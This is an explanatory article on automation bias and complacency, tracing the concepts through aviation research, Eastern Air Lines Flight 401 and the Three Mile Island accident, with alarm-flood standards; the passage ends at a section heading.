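# Automation bias: how operators came to over-trust automated systems, from the autopilot to AI agents

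## What automation bias is and where the idea came from

Automation bias is the tendency to use an automated system's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. Psychologists working with NASA named it in 1996 during research on airline cockpits, and the term has since spread to other fields. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applies it to artificial intelligence and cites harms that range from false legal accusations to deaths. The European Union's AI Act also mentions it by name. In all these settings, the operator is the person who runs or supervises the system, such as a pilot, a control-room worker, a driver, or someone who has handed a task to an AI program.

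The problem is easiest to see in the autopilot. A simple autopilot holds the heading and altitude the pilot selects. Instruments measure any drift, and the autopilot moves the control surfaces to correct it. More advanced versions follow a route. *Flight-Deck Automation* (Wiener and Curry, 1980) described how crews typed the latitude and longitude of each checkpoint into a navigation computer before departure, so that the autopilot could steer from one to the next. One crew in the southern hemisphere entered their starting position as a northern latitude. Neither the crew nor the computer detected the error until after take-off, and the aircraft had to turn back because nobody could reset the unit in the air.

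Engineers use the term supervisory control for work in which a machine performs the task and a person sets its goals, watches it and steps in when needed. Prinzel (2002), in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, traces the worry about what this does to pilots to a 1974 work by Sheridan and Farrell. Wiener and Curry pointed out that a pilot monitors an autopilot but a warning system monitors the pilot, and that an aircraft can have a great deal of one kind of automation and little of the other.

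### The terms

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Using an automated system's output in place of seeking and weighing information oneself | A writer accepts every change that a spelling checker proposes, without rereading the sentences |
| Omission error | Missing a problem because the automated system did not report it | A driver backs into a low post because the parking sensor stayed silent |
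| Commission error | Following an automated instruction or recommendation that other available information contradicts | A driver follows the satnav past a no-entry sign |
| Automation complacency | Checking an automated system less often than its real failure rate warrants, so that the operator misses faults or notices them late | Someone who pays bills by direct debit stops opening the statements and discovers a double charge a year later |
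| Misuse | Relying on automation too much | A driver leaves cruise control on along an icy, winding road |
| Disuse | Rejecting or ignoring automation that would help | A tenant takes the battery out of a smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone makes toast |
| Calibrated trust | Trust that matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand | Someone plans a picnic around tomorrow's forecast but not around the one for three weeks ahead |

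Complacency and automation bias are easy to confuse. In the lecture slides *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, Wickens distinguishes them by what the operator fails to look at. Complacent operators stop monitoring the process that the automation is running, while operators who show automation bias follow the system's recommendation without looking at the data behind it. A customer who pays bills by direct debit is therefore complacent once they stop reading their statements, even if every payment so far has been correct. Automation bias occurs only when someone has a judgement to make and lets the system's output settle it.

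Complacency and automation bias overlap in omission errors, where the operator misses something because the aid gave no alert and nobody was checking. Researchers had mostly studied the two separately until Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), proposed a single model of both, based on attention. They also found that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Complacent operators are therefore often busy, not idle and self-satisfied as the everyday sense of the word suggests.

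The psychologist Linda Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, defines commission errors to include both following a directive without checking it and following it despite having seen contrary evidence. Such errors are not necessarily foolish. In November 1976, a Texas International DC-9 was about to lift off from Denver at roughly 150 knots when its stall warning went off and the control column began to shake. Airspeed and pitch both looked normal, but the crew believed the warning and abandoned the take-off. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and was severely damaged, and some passengers were injured. The crew's decision closely fits the definition of a commission error, but Wiener and Curry, who recount the case, thought the pilots probably had little choice, since they had a split second to decide and carrying on in an aircraft that would not fly could have been much worse.

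### Where the words came from

"Complacency" entered the technical vocabulary through NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which opened on 15 April 1976 and let pilots, controllers and others report hazards in confidence. It received 1,464 reports in its first three months. Prinzel attributes the standard definition to the system's coding manual, which defines complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". In 1981 Wiener shortened this definition to a psychological state with "a low index of suspicion".

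Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*, did not use the word in their first summary of the reports. They did warn that growing automation, in the air and on the ground, had brought human problems whose potential for serious trouble people might not fully understand. One of their examples came from the Miami air traffic control centre, where radar data processing failed for five minutes on 16 May while the controllers' screens went on showing an apparently normal picture. This is a silent failure, a fault that gives no noticeable warning and leaves the display looking normal. It also exposes a weakness in the definition of complacency. The Miami controllers' assumption that all was well was false, but it is hard to say what should have told them so, and "unjustified" is a verdict that people tend to reach afterwards.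 (Critics go further and object, in SKYbrary's account, that definitions of this sort merely replace one label with another.)

Earl Wiener, of the University of Miami, and Renwick Curry, of NASA, wrote the first broad treatment of the subject for the cockpit. They wrote that by 1980 the question had become whether a given function should be automated, rather than whether it could be, and they suspected that cockpit automation might already have gone too far. They credited the ground proximity warning system, which alerts crews when they fly too close to terrain, with a dramatic fall in crashes into terrain after 1974, even though pilots complained of its false alarms. But they doubted that designers could eliminate human error through automation.

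Their most telling case is a Nord 262, a twin-engined propeller aircraft, that took off from Los Angeles in March 1979. It carried a device that detects a loss of engine power and turns that engine's propeller blades edge-on to the air, so that the crew will not shut down the wrong engine in a hurry. A hydraulic hose in the sensing mechanism broke, and the device turned the right propeller's blades edge-on even though that engine was running well. The crew then shut down the left engine, the kind of mistake the device was meant to prevent, and people died when the aircraft came down in the Pacific.

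Their evidence on complacency itself was thinner. They quoted a flight training manager who had noticed "inactivity or complacency" in good first officers who went back to the older Boeing 707 to train as captains after as little as eight or nine months on the highly automated L-1011. This is one manager's impression, but the airline seems to have taken it seriously, since it doubled the en-route training time for such pilots.

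Kathleen Mosier and Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" in 1996. They treated reliance on an aid as a heuristic, a mental shortcut that replaces a careful search for information. Like other shortcuts, it usually gives the right answer but produces errors when people apply it indiscriminately. Researchers could count these omission and commission errors, which they could hardly do with self-satisfaction. In Skitka's comparison of people working with and without an aid, those with the aid did better overall but missed more of the events that it failed to announce.

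In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley extended the terminology to cover relying on automation too little as well as too much. They defined use as the operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect, which false alarms commonly cause. Part of the reason is that false alarms can far outnumber real ones when faults are rare. Suppose a fault occurs on one flight in 1,000, and an alarm catches every fault but also sounds on one healthy flight in 100. Over 1,000 flights, crews will hear about ten false alarms and one real one, and pilots will learn to ignore the alarm even though it never misses a fault. Parasuraman and Riley argued that designers set alarms badly when they don't account for how rare the fault is.

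Their fourth word, abuse, refers to designers and managers automating a job without due regard for how this affects human performance, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product of the machine's. Abuse can lead to misuse and disuse, so it is hard to treat over-trust purely as the operator's failing.

John Lee and Katrina See, in a 2004 review of research on trust in automation, treated calibration as central to the subject. Wickens draws the idea as a graph, with the system's reliability on the horizontal axis and the operator's trust on the vertical axis. Trust is calibrated where it rises in step with reliability. Complacency and automation bias lie above that line, and operators who ignore the system or turn it off fall below it. More trust is therefore not better or worse in itself, and a warning to "be careful with the computer" can do harm if the computer is better than the operator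 believes.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, explained how automation creates the conditions for these errors. She dealt mainly with industrial process plants and took some examples from aircraft. She defined an irony as a set of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one might expect. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, still use the word in this tradition, to mean a solution that makes a problem larger.

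The argument starts with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and wants to remove them, although the designer's own mistakes can be a major source of operating trouble. The designer automates what can be specified in advance and leaves the operator whatever nobody could work out how to automate. Since no one planned these leftovers as a job, they form "an arbitrary collection of tasks", often with little thought given to supporting the person who does them. The operator typically still has to watch the automatic system and take over, or call someone who can, when it goes wrong.

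Taking over requires manual skill. Experienced operators can change a plant's output smoothly with few adjustments, while a novice makes it swing around the target. Physical skills fade without practice, a loss now known as deskilling, so a veteran who has spent years watching a screen may handle the plant like a beginner. If the readings then start to swing, the operator will struggle to tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or their own clumsy correction. Some operators seem to have anticipated this problem. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift to keep the operators from switching the process to manual.

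Operators' knowledge fades without use, as their skill does. People recall more easily what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, which classroom teaching cannot replace. Former manual operators monitored the first automated plants, and Bainbridge feared that these plants relied on skills later generations would never acquire. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must respond to an alarm immediately has no time for this and has to decide with minimal information.

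These problems matter most when the operator has to take over. Something has gone wrong, so the situation probably calls for unusual actions. The operator needs to be more skilled and less busy than average, but is instead out of practice because of the automation and suddenly overloaded.

Monitoring an automated system is no easier. Bainbridge, citing vigilance experiments that Mackworth published in 1950, held that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention on a display for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can alert the operator to a fault, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a written log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A good automatic controller can even hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control.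 If the plant installed a computer because it weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, no person can check its decisions as it makes them.

Bainbridge drew on other people's studies and ran no experiment for the paper. The half-hour limit is the step in the argument most open to question. Wiener and Curry had already observed that people in vigilance studies mostly had to detect simple things such as a light, while a pilot who checks the fuel has to combine speed, distance and rate of consumption. They listed whether this more complex monitoring also gets worse with time as an open question. The evidence for the loss of skill was stronger, since airline trainers had seen it in pilots who used automatic equipment heavily, although in 1980 Wiener and Curry knew of no accident in which it had been cited as a cause.

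Bainbridge suggests that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that isn't possible. A simulator cannot reproduce faults that nobody has imagined, so training has to teach general strategies. Drilling operators in procedures is a strange way to prepare them for a job that exists because procedures do not cover everything. The last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

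### Why over-trust is hard to see from inside

An operator who relies too much on a system has usually had good reason to rely on it. Wickens gives the example of a failure that occurs 0.1% of the time across all users, and that a typical user never encounters. If an aid has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong on each use, an operator has about a 61% chance (0.999^500) of seeing no failures in 500 uses. At that stage, most operators have had the same experience they would have had with a perfect aid.

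Skipping the check is often the right decision, too. If *p* is the chance that the output is wrong, *L* the loss that a check would prevent and *c* the effort of checking, measured in the same units as the loss, then a check is worth making when *c* is less than *p* × *L*. If *p* is one in 1,000, the loss has to be more than 1,000 times the effort. A wrong altitude on an airliner could cause a loss that large, unlike a typing error in a message to a friend. Complacency means checking less than this calculation justifies, but operators cannot do the calculation directly, because *p* is unknown and they have seen no errors so far, which suggests that it is zero. Each skipped check also saves a little effort, and at an error rate of one in 1,000, nothing bad follows 999 times out of 1,000.

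Wiener and Curry suggested that operators of very unreliable machines expect malfunctions and become adept at handling them, while operators of very reliable machines seldom have to handle any. They worried most about systems in between, which work well enough to seem highly reliable but fail often enough for that impression to matter.

How much operators say they trust a system is often a poor guide to how much they depend on it. Wickens notes that trust, which is an attitude, correlates positively with dependence, which is a behaviour, but often only weakly. Operators who sincerely distrust a system can still follow it when their workload is high or their employer insists.

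Wickens suggests letting operators experience a failure in a simulator during training, so that their first does not happen at work. Bainbridge had considered artificially raising the failure rate of the working system to keep operators attentive, but rejected the idea because they would then stop trusting the system at all.

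## Eastern Air Lines Flight 401, 1972: a crew that stopped watching the autopilot

On the night of 29 December 1972, an Eastern Air Lines jet flew into the Everglades, west of Miami, with its autopilot on and all three engines running. The only failure investigators found in its systems was a pair of burnt-out light bulbs. Of the 176 people aboard, 99 died in the crash, and two survivors later died of their injuries. The aircraft, a Lockheed L-1011, had been in service for four months, so its experienced crew was still fairly new to it. Captain Robert Loft had flown 29,700 hours, but only 280 in this type. First officer Albert Stockstill had 306 hours in it, and flight engineer Donald Repo had 53.

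The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the United States, had unusually good evidence. The aircraft carried a cockpit voice recorder and a new type of data recorder that yielded 62 kinds of measurement. These recordings let investigators reconstruct the flight almost second by second in the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc., L-1011, N310EA* (1973).

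### The last eight minutes

When the crew lowered the wheels to land at Miami, the green light that should have shown the nose gear was down and locked did not come on. Loft raised and lowered the gear again, but the light stayed dark. At 23:34 the crew told the tower they would have to circle. They climbed to 2,000 feet and turned out over the Everglades, where there was no moon and there were almost no lights on the ground. At 23:36:04 Loft told Stockstill, who was flying, to engage the autopilot.

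Everyone in the cockpit then worked on the light. According to *Lockheed Model L-1011*, a later review of the accident by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, Repo ran a test that should have lit every indicator, but the nose-gear light stayed off. This suggested that the light itself was faulty, but it didn't prove that the gear was down. Stockstill pulled out the lens assembly, which jammed when he tried to put it back. Loft sent Repo to the electronics bay under the cockpit to look through an optical sight at two rods that line up when the nose gear is locked. Repo came back and reported that it was pitch dark. The sight needed light from a lamp in the wheel well, which was switched on from the captain's seat. The crew seem to have thought that the lamp came on whenever the gear was down. An Eastern maintenance specialist who was riding in the cockpit went below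 to help.

Meanwhile, at 23:37:24, the aircraft had dipped 100 feet. About half a minute later, a small nose-up correction stopped the loss, and the aircraft flew roughly level for a while. Then, 160 seconds before impact, the first of several reductions in engine power began, and the aircraft started to descend. At 23:40:38, as it passed 1,750 feet, a half-second chime warned that it had strayed 250 feet from the selected altitude. Nobody mentioned the chime or corrected the descent.

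A minute later the Miami approach controller noticed a reading of 900 feet on the radar display and asked, "how are things comin' along out there?" The crew said they would like to come back in, and began the turn. At 23:42:05 Stockstill said, "We did something to the altitude", then asked whether they were still at 2,000 feet. Loft exclaimed, "Hey, what's happening here?" The aircraft, whose nose gear had been down and locked throughout, hit the marsh at 23:42:12, descending at about 3,000 feet per minute.

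### What the crew did not know about the autopilot

The L-1011's autopilot had several modes, and the same control or display could mean different things in different modes. In the command modes, the autopilot flew whatever heading, pitch or route the crew had selected. In its basic mode, control wheel steering, it kept the aircraft at its present angle, and a pilot could change that angle with light pressure on the control column. Altitude hold could be on in either kind of mode. If a pilot pushed or pulled the column hard enough, the autopilot dropped altitude hold and went back to keeping the nose at a fixed angle.

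| | Altitude hold on | Altitude hold released |
|---|---|---|
| What the autopilot keeps steady | Altitude | The angle of the nose |
| Effect of reducing engine power | The autopilot adjusts the nose to stay at the same altitude | The aircraft descends unless a pilot raises the nose |
| Effect of pushing the column | A push of 15 or 20 pounds, depending on the computer in use, releases altitude hold | Even a light push lowers the nose |
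| "ALT" sign on the pilots' panels | Lit | Dark |

Loft told Repo to go below at about the time of the first dip, and the NTSB thought he might have leaned on the column as he turned to speak. It could not prove this, but the dip showed that something had released altitude hold. The autopilot's pitch channel was in control wheel steering for the last 288 seconds.

There was little sign of the change in the cockpit. A small light above the instrument panel went out, and so did the "ALT" sign in front of each pilot. The lever that engaged the autopilot stayed where it was, and the warning for a disconnected command mode did not appear. The autopilot also still controlled the heading. Stockstill selected a new one about half a minute after the dip, and the aircraft turned onto it, so a pilot who checked only the compass would have had reason to think the autopilot was still flying the aircraft.

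The aircraft also had two mismatched pitch computers, one that released altitude hold at 15 pounds of force and another that released it at 20. If the 15-pound computer was in use, a push between those two figures would have turned off Loft's "ALT" sign but left Stockstill's lit, wrongly indicating to the first officer that altitude hold was still engaged. Lockheed had offered an optional modification in July 1972 to lower the 20-pound threshold. The NTSB decided that the mismatch was not critical because Stockstill would normally have used the 20-pound computer, but it could not establish which one was in use.

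Eastern's rules made the crew less likely to understand control wheel steering. Its pilots learned about this mode in training but had little practice with it, because the company required them to fly in the command modes. A nudge to the controls could still put the aircraft into control wheel steering. The NTSB concluded that the crew did not know how little force would tilt the aircraft in this mode, and learned during its inquiry that other pilots did not know either.

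### Over-trust, divided attention or a poor display

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the crew's failure to monitor the flight instruments during the last four minutes and to detect the descent in time, because the landing-gear light had distracted them. It left the autopilot out of this statement. (It also considered a tumour in Loft's brain, which might have narrowed his side vision, but his family and colleagues had seen no sign of this and the board ruled it out as a cause.)

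The board discussed over-trust in its analysis instead. It wrote that crews rely more on automatic equipment as it becomes more reliable, and then put supervising the flight second to whatever seems more pressing. Pilots testified that they depended on the autopilot more than its designers had expected. Later writers have been more direct. *Learning by Deadly Example* (Bigelow, 2021) uses the crash to introduce "automation complacency" to the car industry, and a former accident investigator writes in Aviation Lessons Unlearned's *Aircraft Accidents and Lessons Unlearned VI* that less trusting pilots might have paid more attention.

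The best evidence for this view is the reduction in power, which the NTSB believed one or both pilots made on purpose because the aircraft was going faster than they wanted. Pilots who reduce power in level flight need to watch their altitude, unless they think something else is controlling it. Stockstill's last question also supports this view, since he apparently still expected to be at 2,000 feet. A one-second look at the altimeter was clearly worth the effort with a whole aircraft at stake, so skipping it was complacency, and the result was an omission error.

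But over-trust does not explain why the crew seem not to have heard the chime. People who rely on automatic equipment ought to notice its alerts. It seems more likely that the crew had no attention to spare. Good practice and Eastern's training both required one pilot to watch the flight at all times, and the NTSB found that Loft had not made sure anyone was doing so.

A later accident supports this second explanation. On 28 December 1978, a United Airlines DC-8 circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while its crew dealt with a landing-gear problem and prepared for an emergency landing. It ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation A-79-47* (1979) lists Flight 401 first among five earlier accidents in which, as in Portland, the crew either fixated on one problem or failed to make the captain understand a concern. The United captain neglected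 the fuel although no autopilot had misled him, so a crew can evidently lose track of the flight without trusting a machine too much.

I think the autopilot still contributed, because it made the distraction possible. Stockstill could hardly have worked on a lens assembly for several minutes while flying by hand. The autopilot freed both pilots to deal with the light, and then nobody monitored the autopilot. Over-trust and divided attention are therefore hard to separate here, as one would expect from Parasuraman and Manzey's account of complacency. Laboratory experiments have also found that whether people miss automation failures depends on competing tasks.

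There is a strong but limited case against the display. The FAA's view is that pilots should get an unmistakable signal when an autopilot unintentionally leaves its selected mode, but the L-1011 only turned off a few small lights. The altitude warning was also weaker than it should have been. Lockheed's system paired a chime with a flashing amber light, but on Eastern's aircraft the light did not work below 2,500 feet, perhaps to spare pilots needless alerts on visual approaches. A crew holding at 2,000 feet therefore got only a half-second chime.

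The NTSB reasonably answered that the altimeters, the vertical speed indicators and several other instruments all showed a descent, whatever the mode lights showed. The poor display explains how altitude hold could go off unnoticed, but not why two pilots then missed a descent of 2,000 feet. I think they missed it because nobody was assigned to monitor the flight, and nobody felt the need for a monitor because they trusted the autopilot.

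The controller made the opposite mistake and doubted a correct altitude reading of 900 feet, because readings on the Miami radar were sometimes wrong for up to three sweeps. Controllers had no duty to warn crews about altitude, and this one was also handling five other flights. The crew's calm reply removed any remaining worry. It would have been more useful to ask the crew for their altitude, since there were still 32 seconds before the crash.

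### What aviation changed

In response to the crash, the NTSB asked for a lamp switch next to the optical sight, a placard explaining how to use it, and an amber altitude light that worked below 2,500 feet. According to the FAA, a design change added the switch, and Eastern appears to have had to modify its altitude alerts.

The board also asked the FAA to work out how controllers could help when they saw an aircraft well off its altitude. In November 1976, the FAA's *Minimum Safe Altitude Warning (MSAW)* (1976) announced a new function, for the same type of radar system that Miami had used, that alerts controllers when an aircraft is too close to the ground or soon will be. This closely matches the board's request. But the FAA had deliberately inhibited the warning on Guam when a Korean Air 747 hit a hill there in 1997, killing 228 people. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation A-00-7 through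 -18* (2000) lists that decision among the contributing causes.

Flight 401 had less influence on ground proximity warning systems, which alert the pilots themselves. The FAA was already writing a rule to require them when the NTSB finished its report. The board, which had asked for such devices before, urged the FAA to hurry. Congress made them compulsory only after a Trans World Airlines 727 struck a mountain in Virginia in 1974. The FAA describes the Miami crash as one in a series of similar crashes rather than the catalyst for the requirement.

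*The performance of warning systems in avoiding controlled-flight-into-terrain (CFIT) accidents*, a 1982 paper based on accident data and confidential reports, concludes that both the cockpit and radar warnings worked well, which supports Wiener and Curry's favourable view of the cockpit ones. It finds no evidence that false alarms from either had caused an accident. It attributes part of their success to the persistence of the alarms, which the Miami chime lacked. Pilots can still ignore a persistent alarm. Wiener and Curry describe a captain who continued a landing after three ground proximity warnings, crossed the start of the runway 61 knots too fast and ran off the far end.

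Several causes led to crew resource management, which trains crews to share tasks and challenge one another. According to the FAA, captains in 1972 had absolute control and other crew members tended to wait for orders. Under crew resource management, Loft might have flown the aircraft himself, given Stockstill the checklist and the radio, and sent Repo to inspect the gear. NASA and the airlines discussed the idea at a workshop in 1979, where the psychologist Robert Helmreich argued that a crew's response depends on both personality and circumstances, and is best studied by assessing whole crews on full missions.

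In the same year, the NTSB responded to the Portland crash by recommending that captains learn a more participative style and other crew members learn to be assertive. It acknowledged that NASA and several airlines were already working on such training. The FAA counts Flight 401 among the accidents that led to crew resource management, but calls Portland the catalyst for making it mandatory. It says United was the first airline to adopt the training, in 1981, although Sellards, in *Cockpit Resource Management at USAir*, dates United's programme to 1979. The FAA included the training in a voluntary scheme in 1990 and later required it. Helmreich, Chidester and colleagues (1990) acknowledged that people were still asking whether it worked a decade after the workshop, despite the money airlines and air forces had spent on it.

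This training assigns someone to watch the autopilot, but it doesn't make the autopilot's modes easier to read. Gawron's list of accidents in *Automation in Aviation* (2019) begins with Flight 401 and includes an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in January 1992. Its crew had apparently set a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees.

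## Three Mile Island, 1979: a misleading indicator light and too many alarms

On 28 March 1979, one of the two reactors at the Three Mile Island power station, near Middletown, Pennsylvania, partially melted down, and it never ran again. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* describes the accident as the most serious in the history of US commercial nuclear power. The roughly two million people around the plant received an average radiation dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray, and studies found no detectable effect on their health.

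The operators at Three Mile Island knew within moments that they had a problem, whereas the crew of Flight 401 did not realise anything was wrong with their flight until its last seconds. But the operators trusted an indicator light that misled them about the cause of the problem, then cut back an automatic cooling system that was responding correctly.

### The reactor and its relief valve

Water, called the coolant, carries heat from the reactor's core to the steam generators. There the heat boils a separate supply of water, and the steam drives a turbine. The coolant is far hotter than water's ordinary boiling point and stays liquid only because the plant keeps it under high pressure, as in a pressure cooker. If the pressure drops far enough, the coolant boils.

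A tank called the pressuriser, connected to the coolant pipes, controls the pressure. It holds water with a cushion of steam on top. Water barely compresses but steam compresses easily, so the cushion absorbs changes in the coolant's volume. If the pressure gets too high, a relief valve at the top of the tank opens, lets some steam out and closes again. If the pressure falls too low, emergency pumps start automatically and force more water into the system.

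The reactor vessel had no water-level gauge. It was always full in normal operation, so nobody had seen a need for one. Operators looked at the water level in the pressuriser instead and assumed that if there was enough water there, the core was covered.

### The first hours

At about 4 a.m., the pumps that supplied the steam generators stopped. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, but a reactor core keeps producing heat after shutdown. The pressure rose and the relief valve opened, as it should have, but it stuck open when the pressure fell.

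The light on the control panel indicated that the relief valve had closed. In fact, the light showed only that the control system had sent the valve a signal to close, as the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (often called the Kemeny Commission) established. The operators relied on the light and did not heed other signs that the valve was open. Coolant escaped for more than two hours, until someone closed the block valve in the same line. The plant's emergency procedure for a stuck relief valve did not state that the reactor would keep losing coolant unless someone closed the block valve.

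The emergency pumps had started automatically and were replacing the lost water. But the water level in the pressuriser was rising, because the falling pressure let water elsewhere in the system boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressuriser. The gauge correctly showed that the pressuriser was nearly full, while the system as a whole was losing water.

The operators had learned to keep the water in the pressuriser at a set level. They feared that it would fill completely, or "go solid", leaving no steam cushion to absorb changes in pressure. They therefore cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Later the main coolant pumps began to vibrate because the pressure was so low, and the operators switched them off. With little water going in and nothing to circulate what remained, the top of the core boiled dry.

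The commission estimated that the metal tubes around the fuel failed in about 90% of the rods. Hot metal reacted with steam to produce hydrogen, which burned or exploded inside the containment building within ten hours and raised the pressure there by 28 pounds per square inch. The commission concluded that the core would not have been damaged, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the emergency pumps alone.

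### Trusting the light and overriding the pumps

In Parasuraman and Riley's terms, the operators' reliance on the light was misuse, and cutting back the emergency pumps was disuse. The first mistake gave the operators a reason for the second. If the relief valve were closed, as they believed, nothing would be leaking through it, and a rising level in the pressuriser would suggest too much water.

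Neither label fits perfectly. The light was a simple device that made no recommendation, so following it was not a textbook commission error, although the operators did use it in place of information that contradicted it. "Disuse" describes what they did with the emergency pumps, but there is little sign that they distrusted the pumps as machines. They were following a rule about the water level that worked well in normal operation but conflicted with what the pumps were doing.

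General advice to trust automation less might have led the operators to check the valve, but it would have given them no reason to leave the pumps running. They needed to know what the light and the pumps were each responding to, so that they could trust the light less and the pumps more.

Engineers can avoid part of the problem by distinguishing command indication, which shows what the control system has told a piece of equipment to do, from state indication, which shows what the equipment is actually doing, usually through an attached sensor. A phone that marks a message as "sent" gives a command indication, while "delivered" is closer to a state indication. Command indications are cheap because the signal already exists and nobody has to fit a sensor to a hot, inaccessible valve. They also match the valve's real position as long as the valve works, so an operator could watch such a light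 for years without learning what it measures. The light is wrong only when the valve fails to respond to a command, which is when the operator most needs to know the valve's position.

State indications have weaknesses too. Sensors can fail without warning, as they did on the *Royal Majesty* and at Buncefield, and people can miss a light that is working. At Three Mile Island, maintenance tags hung from the control panel to mark equipment that was out of service. Operators told the President's Commission that one tag had covered an indicator light for a valve in the emergency supply to the steam generators.

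### Was it operator error?

Other investigations had concluded that operator error was the fundamental cause. The President's Commission agreed that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators or their supervisors had kept the emergency cooling on, but it thought this explained little without an account of why trained people had turned the cooling down. It concluded that their training had paid too little attention to serious accidents, that the written procedures were confusing enough to lead them to the wrong action, and that the control room was badly designed for an emergency.

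The best evidence for this view is a September 1977 incident at Davis-Besse, a plant whose reactor came from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. A relief valve stuck open, the pressure fell, the level in the pressuriser rose, and the operators also interfered with the emergency pumps. They were lucky that the reactor was running at only 9% power and that they closed the block valve after about 20 minutes. Two crews at different plants misread the same gauge in the same way, so the cause is unlikely to be one crew's carelessness.

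People in the industry had already noticed the danger. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, a senior Babcock & Wilcox engineer warned in a memorandum that the same mistake at full power could well uncover the core, and urged the company to send operators clear instructions. An NRC official pointed out the danger in January 1978, and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, another power company, had analysed how the level could rise while the pressure fell. None of these warnings reached the operators. The commission described this as a lack of "closure", meaning that people raised safety questions and sometimes studied them, but nobody made sure the answers reached those who needed them.

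The regulator had concentrated on large pipe breaks, which happen too fast for operators to do much. But a government-funded study had shown in 1974 that small leaks were much more likely and could be just as damaging. The commission calculated from the study's figures that an accident like this one should have been expected within the country's 400 or so reactor-years of operation.

This does not entirely clear the operators, who had a pressure reading that was hard to reconcile with a closed valve and a full system, and more than two hours to think about it. But engineers and managers who joined them also had trouble working out what was happening, and even after supervisors took charge, it took a long time for anyone to fully recognise the damage to the core.

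### More than 100 alarms

The control room made the diagnosis harder. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones. The computer's printer, which listed the alarms in order, fell more than an hour behind and at one point jammed, losing part of the record. Several instruments went off scale. Some of the most useful indicators were on the back of the control panel, out of sight from the operators' normal positions.

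Engineers now call this an alarm flood. It happens because designers usually set each alarm separately, on one temperature, pressure or level, and a single fault can disturb dozens of these at once. Operators may have no idea what the fault is even when every alarm is correct. At Three Mile Island, the panel displayed the coolant's pressure and temperature, but nothing showed directly that the water was turning to steam. The operators would have had to work this out from those two readings while the alarms were sounding.

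The alarms were of little use even on an ordinary day. One shift supervisor testified that there had never been fewer than 52 of them lit. Operators who see 52 warnings during a normal shift have to learn to disregard them, and can then easily miss a 53rd. (Repeated approval prompts from AI agents can encourage a similar habit.) Burns and Roe, which designed the control room, had recognised the danger of too many alarms but never resolved it. After an incident in April 1978, an operator complained to his superiors about the control room, but the company that ran the plant took no corrective action.

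Investigators had better information than the operators. Babcock & Wilcox had installed a temporary data recorder during the plant's startup and never removed it. The recorder, which the NRC did not require, preserved much of the data the commission later used to reconstruct the accident.

### Milford Haven and the alarm guides

On 24 July 1994, operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, also faced a misleading valve indication and too many alarms. A control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open, according to *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive. Liquid built up behind the valve and overflowed into the pipes leading to the refinery's flare, and one of them gave way. The escaping hydrocarbons exploded and injured 26 people.

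In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the control room received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. At ten seconds each, reading and acknowledging them would have taken one operator 46 minutes. The screens also gave no overview of the process, so operators could not easily see that more liquid was entering the unit than leaving it. HSE also criticised the attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down, poor maintenance, and a change to the plant whose consequences nobody had assessed. Fewer alarms would have given the operators time to look for the blockage, but would not have fixed all of these problems.

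The industry responded with guides to how many alarms a person can handle. EEMUA, a British association of companies that own industrial plant, published EEMUA 191 in 1999, and the International Society of Automation published a standard, ISA-18.2, in 2009. The standard defines an alarm as a signal of an abnormal condition that requires a timely response from the operator. A message that calls for no action should therefore not be an alarm, and a plant that applies the standard has to review each alarm and decide what the operator should do about it.

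| | EEMUA 191 | ISA-18.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate per operator in normal running | Fewer than one in 10 minutes is acceptable, and more than one a minute is unacceptable | About one in 10 minutes is acceptable, and about two is the most an operator can manage |
| Rate after something goes wrong | Fewer than 10 in the first 10 minutes is manageable, and more than 100 is excessive | More than 10 in 10 minutes is a flood, and floods should take up less than 1% of the time |

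The alarm rate at Three Mile Island was already in the excessive range during the first few minutes. The final rate at Milford Haven was equivalent to 250 alarms in 10 minutes, 25 times the threshold for an alarm flood.

The limits for normal running and for emergencies are both necessary, because an average can conceal a burst of alarms. A plant that produces 144 alarms a day averages one every 10 minutes, which looks acceptable, but all 144 could arrive within 15 minutes. Meeting both limits does not guarantee good alarms. A manager can lower the count by deleting useful ones, and having fewer alarms would not have helped the operators at Three Mile Island if the one remaining light had wrongly indicated that the valve was closed.

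### What the NRC changed

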